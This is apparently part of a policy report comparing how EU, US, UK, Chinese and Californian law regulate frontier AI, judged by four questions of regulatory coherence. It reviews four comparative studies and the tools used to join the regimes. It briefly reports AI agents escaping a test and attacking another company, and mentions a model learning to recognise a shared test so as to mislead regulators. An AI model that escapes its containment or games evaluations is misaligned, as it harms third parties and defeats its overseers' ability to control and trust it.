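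The July incident showed that agents can break out of a professionally run test and attack another company. It also exposed a gap in the Code, which is weak on near misses. But one incident cannot show how often such attacks happen. Anthropic's review found three incidents in more than 140,000 runs, a very rough rate of about one in 47,000, but the company checked its own records, and its tests differed from OpenAI's. Even a rate that low would matter to a company that runs millions of tests.

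The case also cannot show which legal system works best. The EU had the most detailed reporting rules, but its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, and the victim discovered the attack before the developer did. The known cases also come from companies that investigated and published what they found, so a developer with no reported incidents may have safer agents or may not have looked for incidents. The UN Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

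## What comparative studies show about regulatory coherence

Regulatory coherence is the degree to which different authorities cover the same systems, set compatible requirements, accept the same evidence and react alike. The authorities reacted quite differently to the attack on Hugging Face, but one incident is limited evidence. Studies that compare whole bodies of law generally find that the EU, the United States, Britain and China share many principles but regulate in different ways. They contain much less about whether these differences do any harm.

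### Four questions about coherence

Coherence is easier to judge as four separate questions:

1. Do the regimes cover the same systems?
2. Can a company meet both sets of duties at once?
3. Does one authority accept the evidence that a company prepared for another?
4. Do the same facts lead to the same consequence?

Regimes can cover the same system and impose similar duties but differ in how they approve it and enforce their rules. Sharma and colleagues examined a robotic arm for rehabilitation that infers a patient's intended movement from brain signals. The EU, the United States and China all regulate it as a medical device and check it before sale. Many of their requirements overlap, and a manufacturer could probably design one arm that meets all three sets. But the arm would still need a European conformity assessment, a review by the US Food and Drug Administration and approval from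 the Chinese regulator. If it later injured someone, the American regulator might order a recall, while China could revoke the company's licence and hold individuals liable.

Regulatory duties conflict when obeying one law means breaking another. A developer that faces reporting deadlines of five and 15 days can satisfy both by reporting within five. But Chinese data protection law treats brain recordings as sensitive and restricts their transfer abroad, so a manufacturer might be unable to give European assessors the recordings from a Chinese trial. Frontier models could cause a sharper conflict. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, and the US government has reportedly stopped a developer from releasing models to foreign nationals. If the US government applied such an order to European officials, the developer could not comply with both the order and a Commission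 demand for access.

### What the studies compared

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 approach the subject in different ways. Sharma and colleagues followed particular products through three legal systems, and Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for problems companies face when applying the rules. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) and *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, compare national approaches more generally. Du also includes the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes voluntary technical standards.

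| Study | Regimes | Material | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Maamari | EU, US, UK, China | Laws, research, industry papers, interviews and four cases | Judges each regime by five criteria, such as adaptability and transparency |
| Du | EU, US, China, IEEE | Policy documents from 2017 to 2024 | Codes the texts on six dimensions and counts mentions |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | EU, US states, China, Japan, South Korea | Laws, standards and industry guidance | Lists duties, overlaps and gaps |
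| Sharma and colleagues | EU, US, China | Binding duties for three high-risk uses | Codes each duty on four dimensions, such as what triggers it and who enforces it |

Al-Maamari finds that all four governments recognise different levels of risk, but only the EU sorts AI systems into formal tiers. Al-Maamari cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed more than 100 AI systems under the AI Act. The Institute classed 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 percent. Such uncertainty about what one law covers makes it hard to tell whether two laws cover the same systems.

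A more optimistic study from the University of Turku finds that the EU, the United States and China all concentrate on riskier uses of AI and are converging on labels for AI-generated content. The EU and China have binding rules on these labels, and several American states have proposed them.

Kyrychenko and colleagues identify a problem that several regimes share. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and South Korea requires it for high-impact ones, but companies build AI agents so that nobody has to approve each step. Calling this a paradox, as they do, goes too far, because a manager can oversee an agent by limiting its permissions, reading its logs and keeping the power to stop it. Still, the AI Act does not specify how much of this is enough for an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour. The EU and South Korean rules are coherent on oversight, but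 they share this weakness.

Sharma and colleagues found the least agreement on evidence. They applied the research data management principles that records should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. China does best on findability because companies must file many algorithms in official registries. Interoperability is weak everywhere, since companies can rarely reuse records made for one authority with another. The researchers propose "Knowledge Blocks", records in a standard digital format that software could check against several laws. Software could confirm that a risk assessment exists, has a date and names a responsible person, but a European official would still have to decide whether to trust an assessor in China. The researchers have not yet tried the idea in a working organisation.

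According to Sharma and colleagues, the EU acts mostly before harm occurs, the United States acts mostly afterwards, and China combines registration with administrative control. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that authorities can overlap within one jurisdiction. A single decision by an AI system could violate the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and its law on online platforms, and lead to three investigations. They put the possible cumulative fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but that is the AI Act's own maximum for prohibited practices. The data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent and the platform law up to 6 percent, so the three maximums add up to 17 percent. A total that high is very unlikely because EU law limits repeated punishment for the same conduct, but the overlap is still a coherence problem within the EU.

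### Counting words and measuring effects

Du's dissertation is the most systematic attempt to quantify the content of legal texts. In the Chinese documents, 37.9 percent of mentions of regulatory approaches concerned binding legislation, and the emphasis on such legislation grew by 50 percent between 2017 and 2024. On international questions, the EU documents most often mentioned cross-border data flows (32.6 percent), and the American documents most often mentioned international cooperation (34.7 percent).

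These figures measure what officials write about, which may differ from what they do. Repeated promises of legislation in a strategy paper raise the count of mentions without creating any law, while a statute may create a heavy duty in a single sentence. The American figure of 34.7 percent is also a poor measure of the country's willingness to cooperate in 2026, because it covers documents written before the second Trump administration, which has since voted against the UN Panel and rejected global standards.

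The choice of documents also affects the results. Kyrychenko and colleagues say they analysed more than 40 regulatory documents, but their methods section names 35. The list includes security guidance from private organisations alongside statutes, and a customs regulation that the EU repealed in 2014, but not California's SB 53. Du's list of Chinese standards includes one that he attributes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency. Other studies support the broad findings, but these slips are a good reason to distrust precise percentages.

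All of these comparisons also age quickly:

- Du treats the AI Act as the proposal of 2021, with fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. The final law raised the maximum to 7 percent.
- Sharma and colleagues expected the Act to apply in full in August 2026, but legislators postponed the high-risk duties.
- Kyrychenko and colleagues write that Japan has no binding AI rules, although it passed an AI law in May 2025.
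- Digital Watch still presents President Biden's executive order of 2023 as current American policy, more than a year after President Trump rescinded it.

None of the four studies measures whether a law reduced harm. Al-Maamari comes closest, with one case from each jurisdiction. In the first, a German university hospital used AI to examine chest X-rays. Al-Maamari reports better diagnoses and more trust, but also extra staff and costs for the conformity assessment and monitoring that the AI Act requires. The case cannot show what the Act's high-risk rules achieve, because those duties had not begun to apply when he wrote. For medical devices, they are now due in August 2028. The hospital may have been preparing early or complying with older laws on devices and data.

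The other three cases are more useful because they show differences within each country. A manufacturer testing driverless cars had to prove their safety in California but faced fewer conditions in neighbouring states. A British lending company received overlapping guidance from the financial and data protection regulators. In China, local agencies protected facial recognition data to different standards, although the directives came from central government. Giving each country one label, such as "centralised" or "flexible", hides this variation. Al-Maamari does not name the hospital, the companies or the city, so readers cannot easily check the details.

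The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly finds that dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI systems are in use across the field, but that they are fragmented and rarely measure their own effects.

Better studies are possible, though difficult. A researcher could compare developers just above and just below the revenue threshold at which California's full duties apply. If those above it reported more incidents and repaired faults faster, the law would probably be part of the reason. But only a handful of companies train such models, and one unusual developer could change the result. Comparing countries is even harder, because the largest developers operate in all of them. A company that must report to the EU within five days will probably send California its report at the same time, so researchers couldn't isolate the effect of California's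 own deadline.

### Five regimes under the four questions

The matrix applies the four questions to frontier models. It describes the law as it stands, not how well each regime works. The last column covers one case, in which a developer's agents escape from a test and break into another company's systems.

| Regime | Which systems does it cover? | What must the developer do? | What evidence does it accept? | What follows if agents escape? |
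|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model; report serious incidents | The developer's own reports and tests, often with outside evaluation; the Commission can inspect | Questions, required safeguards and possibly fines, if the Act reaches internal tests |
| US federal level | No general law on frontier models | Keep voluntary promises; obey existing laws | Government tests by agreement | Inquiries under existing powers |
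| California | Models above a compute threshold, with full duties only for large developers | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | The developer's own documents | A report if the incident meets the definition; a civil penalty for breaking the law |
| UK | No law on frontier models; regulators cover uses in their own fields | No special duties for frontier developers | Government tests by agreement | Advice, publication and diplomacy |
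| China | AI services offered to the public | Assess security and file with the authorities before launching certain services | The company's assessment, which officials can review | Unclear for a laboratory test; officials can act against a public service |

The EU and California have the most similar rules. Both cover the largest models, and a developer could base its European and Californian safety frameworks on the same tests. They differ most in their enforcement powers. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, while California mainly punishes a company for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework. A developer could therefore comply with California's rules by honestly disclosing a risk that the Commission would find unacceptable.

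Britain and the US federal government also have similar AI rules, since both rely on voluntary tests and existing laws. Yet in September 2026 they disputed who could test new American models first. Their similar rules did not lead them to coordinate, because the dispute was about national control of the technology.

China and the EU both want checks before a product reaches the public. China's checks depend on the service, but the EU's strictest checks depend on the model, so a model used only in a Shanghai laboratory might escape both.

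### Tools for joining the regimes

Governments and standards bodies have developed several tools to make the regimes fit together without making the laws identical.

**International standards.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, publish standards that companies can use in any country. Kyrychenko and colleagues compare three of them. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing a system's effects, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing risk, only offer guidance.

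The standards have given companies a common vocabulary and one certificate that customers in many countries recognise, but the certificate does not establish legal compliance across those countries. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to each product. Kyrychenko and colleagues write in one passage that the Act cites specific ISO standards as a means of compliance. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the Act recognises harmonised European standards, which ISO standards often influence. Those European standards are late.

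In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can now compare these companies, which is a modest advance. But the OECD does not check the answers against the companies' records, and completing the questionnaire does not fulfil a developer's duties under the AI Act or SB 53.

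A mapping table, or "crosswalk", lists the requirements of one framework beside the matching parts of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published several that link its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO standards and to guidance from Japan and Singapore, among others. A company that follows one framework can use a table to see which parts of another it has already covered. However, the tables match requirements by subject better than by strictness. For example, a table could pair the incident reporting rules in the EU's Code of Practice with those in SB 53, even though their deadlines differ by ten days and their definitions of an incident overlap only partly.

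Testing institutes from several countries and the EU's AI Office launched an international network in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The members have run joint tests, including some in several languages and some of agents. This work is relevant to the third question because an authority is more likely to accept a foreign result if its own scientists helped to design the method. But belonging to the network did not prevent the dispute between Britain and the United States over access.

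**Clauses that accept another law** go furthest, since they let one act of compliance count twice. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, which developers can follow instead. Congress has not passed one, so the clause has had little to apply to. Within the EU, an organisation that must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights can build on the assessment it has already made under data protection law. The AI Act also lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU. Neither European clause applies to the rules for frontier models, where an agreement with the United States would matter most.

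The tools have made the most progress on vocabulary and test methods, where no government has to give up any power. They have made the least progress on the fourth question, because none of them specifies what an authority should do about a bad result.

### The case for and against uniform rules

Companies have the most obvious complaint about divergence. As a hypothetical example, suppose a full assessment costs €2 million in each of five regimes and none accepts the others' evidence. The total of €10 million would be a fifth of annual revenue for a company that earns €50 million, but a thousandth for one that earns €10 billion. Divergent rules can therefore protect the largest developers from competition, even if each law is reasonable by itself. Al-Maamari notes that smaller firms already struggle with the AI Act's documentation.

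The public can also lose, because a developer can do its riskiest work where the rules are lightest, and an incident can meet neither of two regulators' definitions. Du describes a related worry, "ethics shopping", in which companies choose the principles that suit them. He proposes a Global AI Governance Council with permanent seats for the EU, the United States, China, India and Brazil, shared risk categories and mutual recognition of rules. The United States has rejected much weaker bodies, so his plan has little chance for now.

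A uniform rule would also have to be acceptable to the most reluctant government. If the EU, the United States and China agreed on one law for frontier models, it would probably be weaker than the EU's present rules, or so vague that each could keep its own practice. Some differences reflect political choices that negotiators should not try to remove. China's rules for generative AI require content to follow "core socialist values", and a democratic government would have good reason to refuse a common standard that included that requirement.

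Differences between AI laws also limit the damage from a mistake. If every country used California's compute threshold, a dangerous model just below it would escape special duties everywhere. Today the EU's lower threshold or China's checks on services offered to the public might still cover it. This protection is especially valuable because governments draw on much the same science, so under uniform laws a scientific error would probably go uncorrected.

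Countries can in principle learn from each other's experiments, as supporters of divergence often argue, but only if someone records the results. The studies so far mostly compare regulatory texts. Until governments publish comparable figures on incidents, delays and costs, legislators learn little from the experiments that companies are paying for.

Al-Maamari considers full harmonisation unlikely in the near future and instead expects agreement on minimum standards for safety-critical systems, perhaps through the OECD or ISO. It would be better to start by harmonising evidence than duties, because governments can accept the same report of a cyber test even if they disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to sell. A common format for incident reports would save companies work and let researchers compare countries without requiring any legislature to change its view of acceptable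 risk. Tests should stay more varied than reporting formats, because a model that learned to recognise a single shared test would mislead every authority that relied on it.
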